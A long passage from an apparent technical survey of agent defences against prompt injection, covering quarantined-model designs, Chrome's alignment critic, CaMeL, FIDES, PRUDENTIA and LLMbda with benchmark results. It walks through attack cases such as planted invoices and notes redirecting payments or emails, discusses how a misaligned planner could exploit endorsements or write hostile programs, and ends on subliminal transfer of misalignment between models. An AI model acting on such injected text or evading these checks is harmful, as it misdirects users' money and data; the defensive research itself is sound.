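Wrongly including one file can still cost the user money. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. The agent stores the details, and the next day the user asks it to pay the invoice. Every step of the plan is what the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. The invoice doesn't need to contain an instruction. A schema can confirm that the account number has the right number of digits, but someone has to compare it with a trusted record of the supplier's account. Systems that label data by origin, which a later section covers, can block such a payment automatically.

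Suppose each model also returned a 200-character summary of its file. The summary could carry about 1,300 bits instead of one and, more importantly, could contain an instruction. If the planner read the summaries, an injection in a hostile file could pass through that file's model to the planner, and the separation would achieve very little.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same problem in an assistant that screens job applications. Isolated models can safely score each CV, although a dishonest applicant can still inflate their own score. But if a model then reads the best CVs to summarize the candidates, injections can affect the summary. Their solution is for the planner to write a sentence with blanks, such as "[candidate] has [number] more years of experience than the others", which software fills in with values from the quarantined models. An applicant may still be able to supply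 a false number but can't change the wording around it.

Some interfaces fall between a yes-or-no answer and free text. For a programming assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model turn unfamiliar code into a strictly formatted list of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. A name of that length, made of letters, digits and underscores, can carry nearly 180 bits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore claim only that an injection is unlikely to survive. For a medical form without open-ended answers, they make the stronger claim that there is no room for an injection.

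### How much feedback other designs allow

Map-reduce and Willison's design are two of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. In another, the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so a customer service agent could send somebody a link to their last order but couldn't answer a question about it.

The plan-then-execute pattern is much more permissive. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted, and may use what it reads to fill in the details. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add an action, but it can change what the email says. In the code-then-execute pattern, the plan is a computer program, as in CaMeL, the subject of the next section.

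The sixth pattern, context minimisation, guards against hostile text in the user's own request. If a customer tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

All six patterns make agents somewhat less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

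### The checker in Google's Chrome agent

Willison's design is hard to apply in a web browser, because an agent that shops or fills in forms has to react to what is on the page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google dealt with this. Chrome's planner reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered web content, and approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. After a rejection, the planner can try again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

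Google took part of the idea from Willison's pattern, but it keeps untrusted text away from the model that can veto actions rather than the model that chooses them. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described the critic, now part of Chrome's auto browse feature, as judging only metadata.

This arrangement gives a weaker guarantee than a planner that never reads untrusted text. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic "directly". A hijacked planner chooses the actions that the metadata describes, so it may influence what the critic sees. The critic is also a language model, and its judgements can be wrong.

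Google therefore added other limits. Chrome is designed to restrict which websites the agent can read and which it can act on, though the first version tracked only one set of sites where the agent could do both. Ordinary software stops the planner from visiting web addresses it made up, since these could contain private data. The agent also tries to get the user's permission before making a purchase or sending a message. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach these boundaries, but Parker gives no figures for how often attacks succeed.

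### If the planner itself is misaligned

Willison's design treats the planner, the controller and the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes text from a hostile website into a request, any injection in it reaches the planner directly. Developers can also easily make mistakes in the controller as they add features, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo all the protection. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" partly for this reason.

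Dongol used a proof-checking program to analyse agents of this kind. Noninterference would be too strict a test, because a useful assistant may answer a stranger's meeting request with the user's free times. Dongol compared each agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent passes if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything the imaginary version wouldn't reveal. In the design with a quarantined model, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but that answer may still do harm later in the plan.

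These proofs assume that the planner is trustworthy and don't cover whether its plans are correct. They also apply only to leaks, so they don't rule out a payment to the wrong account. Girrens and Wang likewise exclude alignment failures from the threats their system addresses.

The design contains a misaligned quarantined model about as well as a hijacked one. Such a model can return false answers and put harmful text into variables, but it can't call a tool. A misaligned planner is much more dangerous because it already has the tools and can misuse them without an injection. The schema doesn't prevent this because it only limits what the planner learns from untrusted text.

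Limits on a misaligned planner have to be placed between it and its tools. A blog post from SIGPLAN (2025), an association of programming-language researchers, describes software that checks every tool the model requests against a list of permitted ones. The post warns that a model denied access to some data might still infer it from data it is allowed to see. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the same problem in 1982.

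Chrome's critic could also stop a misaligned planner, because it judges each action regardless of why the planner proposed it. But Google built both models with Gemini, so a fault that arose in training could affect both. The critic also relies on limited metadata about the action. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the planner deliberately chooses the wrong account, the metadata may show only a payment that the user requested.

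## CaMeL, a system that runs an agent's plan as a restricted program

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner prevents an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but not from supplying the data those actions use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. In the two-model design, the planner produces a plan to read the notes, fetch the document and email it, and no text in the notes can change those steps. But the quarantined model must extract Bob's address from the notes. If somebody has planted an instruction there, the model may return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant will send the document to the attacker.

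This example comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues that appeared at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, in 2026. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds tracking of where each piece of data came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged the flaw in the two-model design and called CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection whose designers claim strong guarantees.

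*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes protecting control flow from protecting data flow. Protecting control flow means that only the planner decides which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions. Protecting data flow means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values passed to those tools or used to check those conditions. The two-model design protects only control flow, while CaMeL is meant to protect both.

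### From a request to a checked program

CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
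document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes all five lines before any tool has opened the notes, so it needs a description of the form each tool's output will take. Debenedetti and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with rules about what happens over time, explains that the interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values also inherits their sources. In the example, the address comes from the notes, so the address is untrusted if outsiders can edit the notes.

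Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call. One policy might allow an email only if the recipient is a permitted reader of everything in it. If a document's permitted readers are the user, Bob and two colleagues, the interpreter blocks an email that would send it to the attacker's address. Another might allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other address.

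The two records resemble the separate labels for secrecy and integrity that Bell-LaPadula and Biba require, but they apply to individual values rather than whole files or networks. They provide information that a schema can't, since the attacker's address fits the schema as well as Bob's does.

The policies don't make the data correct. If planted text changes the document's title, and Bob is allowed to read both documents, he will receive the wrong one.

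The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model might be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the larger planner would then see only the user's request, not the notes or the document.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti had also helped to create. At its release, *AgentDojo* (2024) had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, and the current version has 949 tests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give its make-up:

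| Type of task | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack messages and web pages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |

Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as stealing money. The data the agent reads includes a planted instruction that serves the attacker's goal.

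In the published results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, CaMeL completed 53.6 per cent of tasks without an attack and 54.5 per cent under attack, and no attack succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures alongside its own runs of an unprotected GPT-4o agent, which completed 83.0 per cent of tasks without an attack and 50.0 per cent under attack. In those runs, 57.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The comparison is rough because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, but it suggests that CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent mainly when there is no attack.

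CaMeL also needs more computation. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own evaluation, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Two attacks elsewhere in CaMeL's published evaluation did count as successes, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains both. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document whose contents the attacker had replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this case outside the threats CaMeL addresses. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack. Such text can mislead the reader without changing the agent's actions.

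AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped all of them with one extra model that removes suspicious text from tool outputs, and the agent still completed 74.1 per cent of tasks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, though other researchers have found successful attacks on every leading model they tested. Stopping every attack in this benchmark is therefore poor evidence of security on its own. CaMeL has a stronger claim to security than a filter because it protects control flow without relying on a model to recognise attacks.

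### How much the policies add

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and then on, which helps to separate the two kinds of protection. In 97 of the 144 security tests, the attack needs an action that should never appear in a program for the user's task. For instance, a program that summarizes recent payments doesn't need a line that sends money. Protecting control flow should be enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47 tests, the program may already contain the action the attacker needs, so the attacker could succeed by changing only the data.

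| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks with them on. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each attempted three times, and some of the attack runs didn't finish. The low number of successful attacks without policies isn't entirely due to CaMeL's design. In the harder group, the models' own resistance to injections was the only defense, and attacks still succeeded in only three of 282 runs.

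Two of the five successful attacks came from the easier group, where the program shouldn't have contained the action the attack needed. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner couldn't know what the file would say, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The attacker's text couldn't add steps to the program, but it only had to select an existing branch.

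A fixed program, like a schema, therefore limits an attacker only as much as it is limited itself.

### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. One limit they name is that users have to specify security policies and keep them up to date.

Three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying a bill. If a policy forbids payments based on untrusted files, the agent can't do these tasks. If the policy allows them, an attacker who can alter a bill can redirect the money. The owner could allow payments only to known suppliers, but then someone has to maintain the list.

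TypeGuard, another system that Garby and colleagues cite, has the same difficulty when it enforces comparable policies on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It completed 15 of the 21 tasks without policies and eight with them, while CaMeL completed seven with policies. TypeGuard's designers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Some of the lost tasks would therefore fail under any secure policy, however well its rules were written.

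When a policy denies an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. But Debenedetti and colleagues share Willison's concern that users will tire of such requests. Willison is also nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and still struggled to understand the access rules of Amazon's cloud service.

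Another approach is to have a model write the policy from the user's request. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested Progent, which does this, on 15 openly available models, most of them small. The policies were often both too lax and too strict. They let 676 of 13,935 attacks succeed, and they blocked between 25 and 77 per cent of the actions that agents attempted under attack. When there was no attack, agents completed 43.8 per cent of tasks with Progent and 59.4 per cent without it.

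Long conversations create a further problem for such policies, because agent software often replaces older messages with a model-written summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that the programming agents Claude Code and Codex inserted these summaries as if the user had written them. In one experiment, the user stated which account should receive the rent, and the agent later read a notice that gave a different account. A policy based on a leading model's summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91 per cent of cases, while a policy based on the user's own words never did. Fei and colleagues recommend giving the policy writer only the user's original messages and checking that nobody has altered, reordered or removed any of them.

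CapLite, the system Xu and colleagues propose, avoids model-written policies. Ordinary software uses the tool descriptions to identify sensitive details, such as recipients and amounts, and allows an action only if the user stated those details in the request. No attack succeeded on any of the 15 models. But the request about Bob's document would need the user's approval every time, because his address appears only in the notes.

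### When the planner writes a faulty program

CaMeL needs a planner that can write working programs. Xu and colleagues also tested it on their 15 models, using its original designers' code and policies. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 (0.14 per cent) succeeded, and 17 of those involved the same small model. Without a defence, 16.7 per cent of attacks succeeded.

However, when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 24.9 per cent of tasks on average, while the unprotected agents completed 59.4 per cent. On eight of the models, more than 15 per cent of attempts ended without a program that would run, and on one model 68 per cent did. CaMeL lets a planner try to repair a faulty program up to ten times, which helps explain why it used an average of 93,700 tokens per attempt, more than three times as many as the unprotected agents.

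These failures were at least safe, because a mistake in a CaMeL program usually means that nothing happens, whereas a mistake in one of Progent's policies can let an attack through. The Australian Signals Directorate wants guards to fail safely in this way, but a system that fails too often gives people a reason to switch it off.

Better planners should help, but only with some failures. Across the Gemma 4 family, the share of attempts without a working program fell from 22.9 per cent on the smallest model to 3.3 per cent on the largest. But GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still completed only 37.5 per cent of the banking tasks with policies on, because the policies block forbidden payments however good the program is.

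### Systems with several agents

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. Many newer systems have a coordinating agent that passes jobs to specialised ones, such as one for databases and another for email. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include CaMeL's co-designer Ilia Shumailov, found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. The coordinating agent may include text from a database in its instructions to the email agent. The email agent's planner treats these instructions as coming from its user, so untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

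This is another case of secure parts forming an insecure whole, which researchers had already found with noninterference. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable in such systems if the agents can freely put tool results into each other's instructions.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each connection between agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, along with the records of its sources and permitted readers. The receiving agent's program can use this data, but the agent's planner never sees it.

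In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. All these tests ran without data policies, so they measure only how well control flow was protected.

On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channels reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

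Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent's program then used them as if they were for the requested dates.

### Agents that use a computer screen

An agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking is much harder to plan for. Foerster and colleagues, a team that includes some of CaMeL's designers, adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write out a response to every situation it can anticipate, such as a page that opens with a request to accept cookies. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. In a typical run, about half of a program's steps were for situations that never arose.

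With the strongest models, the protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of unprotected ones. Some small open models improved by up to 19 per cent, perhaps because the prescribed planning method helped them.

Protecting the data is the main difficulty. A policy can restrict a tool that sends email because the tool's effect is known in advance, but a click might log the user in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's policies. The attacker still can't add steps to the program, but a misleading page can make the quarantined model return false information, which sends the program down the wrong branch. They tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but found weaknesses in both. They conclude that any defence of the data in such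 agents will work only some of the time.

### Indirect leaks and misaligned planners

Information can also leak past CaMeL's records. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter sometimes misses a dependence on secret data, particularly where the secret affects which part of a program runs. A secret can also affect whether a policy blocks a program, so the outcome of one run can reveal up to one bit. If CaMeL tries again, the bits can add up, as the air base checker's verdicts did. Debenedetti and colleagues recognise this problem and censor the error messages that the planner receives between attempts, but they don't prove that this is enough.

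CaMeL trusts the planner because it reads only the user's request, but a planner could still have acquired bad aims in training. The interpreter would check each tool call against the policies whatever the planner's aims. If a misaligned planner wrote a stranger's address into the program for Bob's document, a policy based on the document's permitted readers would block the email. A policy that checked only whether the address came from an untrusted source might allow it, because CaMeL treats the program's own text as trusted. Neither policy would stop the planner from deleting files that the user is allowed to delete.

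CaMeL's policies could therefore restrain a misaligned planner better than the two-model design can, but only if whoever wrote them expected the program itself to be hostile. The evaluations described here all tested attacks by outsiders, and policies written for a hostile planner would probably block even more of the agent's useful work.

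## FIDES and LLMbda, systems that label data as it moves

CaMeL's planner has to write its whole program before it sees any data, which caused many of the failures described above. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time and see results as they arrive, but restricts what the planner may do after reading something untrusted. LLMbda is a small programming language for building agents, with mathematical proofs about how information can move through them. Like CaMeL, both attach labels to every value.

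### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each value an integrity label and a secrecy label. In the tested version, the integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the secrecy label lists the people who may read the value.

A value made from two others takes the stricter label of each kind. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read the air base's mission schedule, which is trusted, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contractor's email, which is untrusted. A summary of both is untrusted, and its permitted readers are

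{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Anything in a conversation can influence a language model's reply, and there is no precise way to tell which parts did. FIDES therefore gives each reply the combined label of the whole conversation.

As in CaMeL, ordinary software checks each tool call against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and its details are trusted. The other allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An attacker can still hijack the agent under this second policy, but the hijacked agent can't send the schedule to Dev.

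### How one email taints a conversation

Suppose Ana asks an agent to read her three latest emails and then reserve a loading bay for tomorrow's fuel delivery.

| Step | What happens | Integrity of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana makes the request | Trusted |
| 2 | The agent reads the emails, one of which is from a stranger | Untrusted |
| 3 | The agent tries to reserve the bay | Still untrusted, so the policy blocks the call |

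Once the stranger's email is part of the conversation, everything the agent proposes is untrusted, even if the email is harmless and has nothing to do with loading bays. Reading trusted material afterward doesn't help, because combining labels can never make them less strict.

Simple labelling therefore prevents agents from completing many tasks. When Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent.

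### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES avoids much of this problem by storing untrusted text in variables, as Willison's two-model design does. It hides a value only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. If mail servers have authenticated the senders, for example, the planner can see who sent each email, while the text of the email appears only as a variable name.

The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. The decision to call the tool is then trusted, even though the variable's contents aren't. A policy for sending messages can therefore require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

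The planner can read a variable's contents by inspecting it, which taints the conversation. It can also send a question about the contents to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that carries the labels of everything the isolated model read.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something before it can choose the next step. If Ana wants the agent to create a calendar entry for any meeting request in her emails, the isolated model can check for a request and return yes or no. The planner inspects only that answer. If it is yes, the isolated model puts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar.

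### When a small answer counts as less risky

Strictly, the yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, so inspecting it should block the calendar entry. To avoid this, FIDES can include an answer's type in its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action based on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

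The justification is that a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which Costa and colleagues consider unlikely to lead to an injection. However, combining the types of two yes-or-no answers gives the yes-or-no type again, so the type doesn't show how many answers the planner has received. Twenty answers have more than a million possible combinations, so limiting the total information that reaches the planner also requires a cap on the number of answers, as with the air base checker's verdicts.

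The type also doesn't measure how much damage an answer can do. In the calendar example, the attacker's email can both produce the "yes" and supply the meeting's details.

Costa and colleagues left enforced output types out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so their results don't show how safe or useful this exception is.

### How FIDES performed

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

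| Agent | Email, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policies on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allow many actions in untrusted conversations and GPT-4o struggled to use variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, its travel score rose to 68 per cent and its average lead grew to 16 points.

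In total, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies. Only 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policies off, about as many as against the best earlier defence Costa and colleagues tested, which removes tools the task doesn't need. With policies on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real breach.

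The perfect score depends on how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targets it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. In ordinary use, somebody has to work out these places in advance. Secrecy labels can also be wrong. The researchers inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the email may have been shared more widely.

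In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

### Choices that reveal secrets

FIDES tracks secrets that the agent copies, but not secrets that its choices reveal. Suppose an agent reads the secret mission schedule and then checks a public website for the weather at either a northern or a southern airfield, depending on the schedule. The request contains no text from the schedule, but anyone who sees the request learns roughly where the mission is going.

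Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which allows leaks of this kind. They considered full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially prevent an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading a secret. Their proof also does not cover timing or the size of network packets, and it assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation. The design treats the user, the models and the tool descriptions as trusted.

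### Asking people to endorse data

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that evaluations should count how often an agent asks the user for approval, since many agents already ask before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks this way needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8.

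Kolluri and colleagues' own system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. In their example, an email contains ten jobs for the agent, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals or endorsements, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 per cent).

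Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but each endorsement also permits more. If the email with ten jobs contains an eleventh that the user overlooks, endorsing the email makes all of it trusted, so the policy no longer blocks the eleventh. The experiments don't measure this risk, because they count requests when there is no attack and assume that a user would notice and stop a harmful action.

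Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent option for secrets, which would let a user declassify a whole document. Whether releasing private information is appropriate often depends on the situation, so they prefer to ask the user about each transfer.

### Forking and clearing conversations in LLMbda

FIDES and CaMeL both build in the separation between a planner and a quarantined model. LLMbda, which Garby and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is a calculus, a programming language small enough to reason about mathematically. It lets programmers construct this separation themselves.

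An LLMbda program can send messages to a language model, fork the conversation, or clear it. A fork runs part of the program in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result. For example, a program can send the model an explanation of the British postcode format once, then fork once for each of three addresses to find its postcode. Each fork contains the explanation but not the other two addresses.

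A program can make a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking the model about an untrusted email in that copy. The email never enters the main conversation. The answer returns to the program but is still labelled untrusted.

The model can also reply with code, which LLMbda runs. This code takes the label of the conversation that produced it, so if the model wrote it after reading an untrusted email, everything the code produces is untrusted too.

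Labels also have to account for what someone can learn when an action doesn't happen. Suppose a program adds a message to a public conversation only if a secret is true. Labeling the conversation secret when the message is added wouldn't prevent a leak, because when the secret is false, the conversation would stay public and the missing message would reveal the secret. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to add the message. CaMeL's interpreter lacks this check, which is one reason it misses some leaks.

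### What the theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language. Because language models' output is partly random, the theorem is about probabilities. Changing only inputs that an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't change the observer's chances of seeing each result, except for differences that could be due to unfinished runs.

More exactly, let p(r) and q(r) be the observer's chances of seeing result r before and after the change. The theorem guarantees that

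Σ max(p(r), q(r)) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers all results the observer can distinguish.

Suppose a program answers "yes" 50 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent when a secret is true, and otherwise never finishes. When the secret is false, it answers "yes" 40 per cent of the time and "no" 50 per cent. The higher percentage for each answer is 50, and the two add up to 100, so the theorem allows this small leak. If the program always finished, and answered "yes" 70 per cent of the time in one case and 30 per cent in the other, the sum would be 140 per cent, which the theorem rules out. If a program always finishes, the chance of each answer must be the same whether the secret is true or false.

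The exception matters because a run also counts as unfinished if LLMbda stops it for breaking a rule. Someone who can see whether a run stopped may learn roughly one bit of information. The theorem covers a single run, so an outside program could still collect more bits by restarting the agent, as with CaMeL's retries. The theorem also covers only final results, not how long a run takes.

LLMbda has an instruction called "endorse", which relabels untrusted data as trusted. A stronger version of the theorem, which Garby and colleagues call insulated, covers programs that use it. This version guarantees that secrets stay equally well protected whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. It doesn't guarantee that endorsed data is safe to act on, so a bad endorsement can still send money to the wrong account.

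### A machine-checked interpreter

Proofs about a language may not hold in practice if its interpreter has a bug. Garby and colleagues wrote both LLMbda's interpreter and their proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They proved the theorems about the same interpreter that calls the model, which they believe is a first for AI agents.

To connect the two, the paper treats the model's replies as entries in an answer book filled in at random before the program starts. With the book fixed, the interpreter behaves predictably. The paper proves that running it with a randomly chosen book gives exactly the probabilities the theory predicts.

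This assumes that the probability of each reply depends only on the current conversation. A service that carried memories between conversations would break that assumption. The proofs also don't cover the code that contacts the model over the internet, and the theory assumes that all the agent's data is inside the program. For their AgentDojo tests, Garby and colleagues used unverified Python code to copy a simulated bank account into LLMbda and back. Someone also has to label the data correctly and put the right checks in the tools.

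### The risk that remains in exceptions

A planner that acts on a quarantined model's answer as if it were trusted endorses that answer, even if it is a single yes or no. The schema only limits how much information the planner endorses. If the quarantined model read a secret, sending its answer to someone who isn't allowed to see that secret also declassifies information.

Garby and colleagues object that in a system like FIDES, an accepted yes or no looks the same whether the designers intended the exception or an attacker is exploiting it. In LLMbda, exceptions are marked with "endorse", so a reviewer can search a program for them and check whether each is justified. Someone still has to decide which ones are harmless, as with the relabelling in McLean's System Z.

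Programmers can also restrict what a program may endorse. One version of the instruction accepts only values from a fixed list, such as five categories of email. An attacker can then only influence which of the five is chosen, which conveys about 2.3 bits of information. Another version can't endorse anything derived from data that the program has already endorsed. This prevents an attacker from using one careless endorsement to run code that makes further endorsements. Garby and colleagues haven't yet proved exactly what either restriction guarantees.

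They tested the unrestricted instruction on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with an agent called Randori. Randori first practises on made-up data, so that it can correct its code without reading anything untrusted. It then writes a final program for the real account. The table shows the results for the two models they tested both with and without endorsement.

| Model | Endorsement | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
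|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | Allowed | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Not allowed | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Allowed | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Not allowed | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

With GPT-5.2 and endorsement allowed, Randori completed 75.0 per cent of tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison is biased in Randori's favour because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. All these percentages are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

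Two of the 432 attacks on the GPT-5.2 version succeeded, both in the same test. As in the successful payment attack on CaMeL, the attacker had replaced the contents of the file of payment instructions. The agent endorsed the payment details and sent the money. Without endorsement, LLMbda would have blocked this payment, but it would also have blocked the payment of any genuine bill.

A fixed list of permitted values wouldn't have helped, because account numbers and amounts vary too much. The exceptions these banking tasks most need are therefore harder to limit than exceptions for values such as categories. Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement depends on the user's decision to trust the file, which no labelling system can check.

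A misaligned planner could exploit these exceptions deliberately. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an attacker could make an agent do anything a user could ask it to do. In LLMbda, a program without endorsements must satisfy every check in the tools, even if a hostile model wrote it. Banning "endorse" from model-written programs would therefore stop a misaligned planner from passing off a stranger's account number from an email as trusted. But, as in CaMeL, the planner could still write an account number of its choice directly into the program.

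## Traits passed between models through restricted data

A strict schema limits what a message can do to the component that reads it, but it gives much less protection when developers use one model's output to train another. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on lists of numbers written by another model can pick up that model's favourite animal, or even its misalignment.

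### From lists of numbers to a favourite animal

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, which uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, then give it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the list. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers train the student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about the animal, and then ask it in 50 different ways what its favourite animal is.

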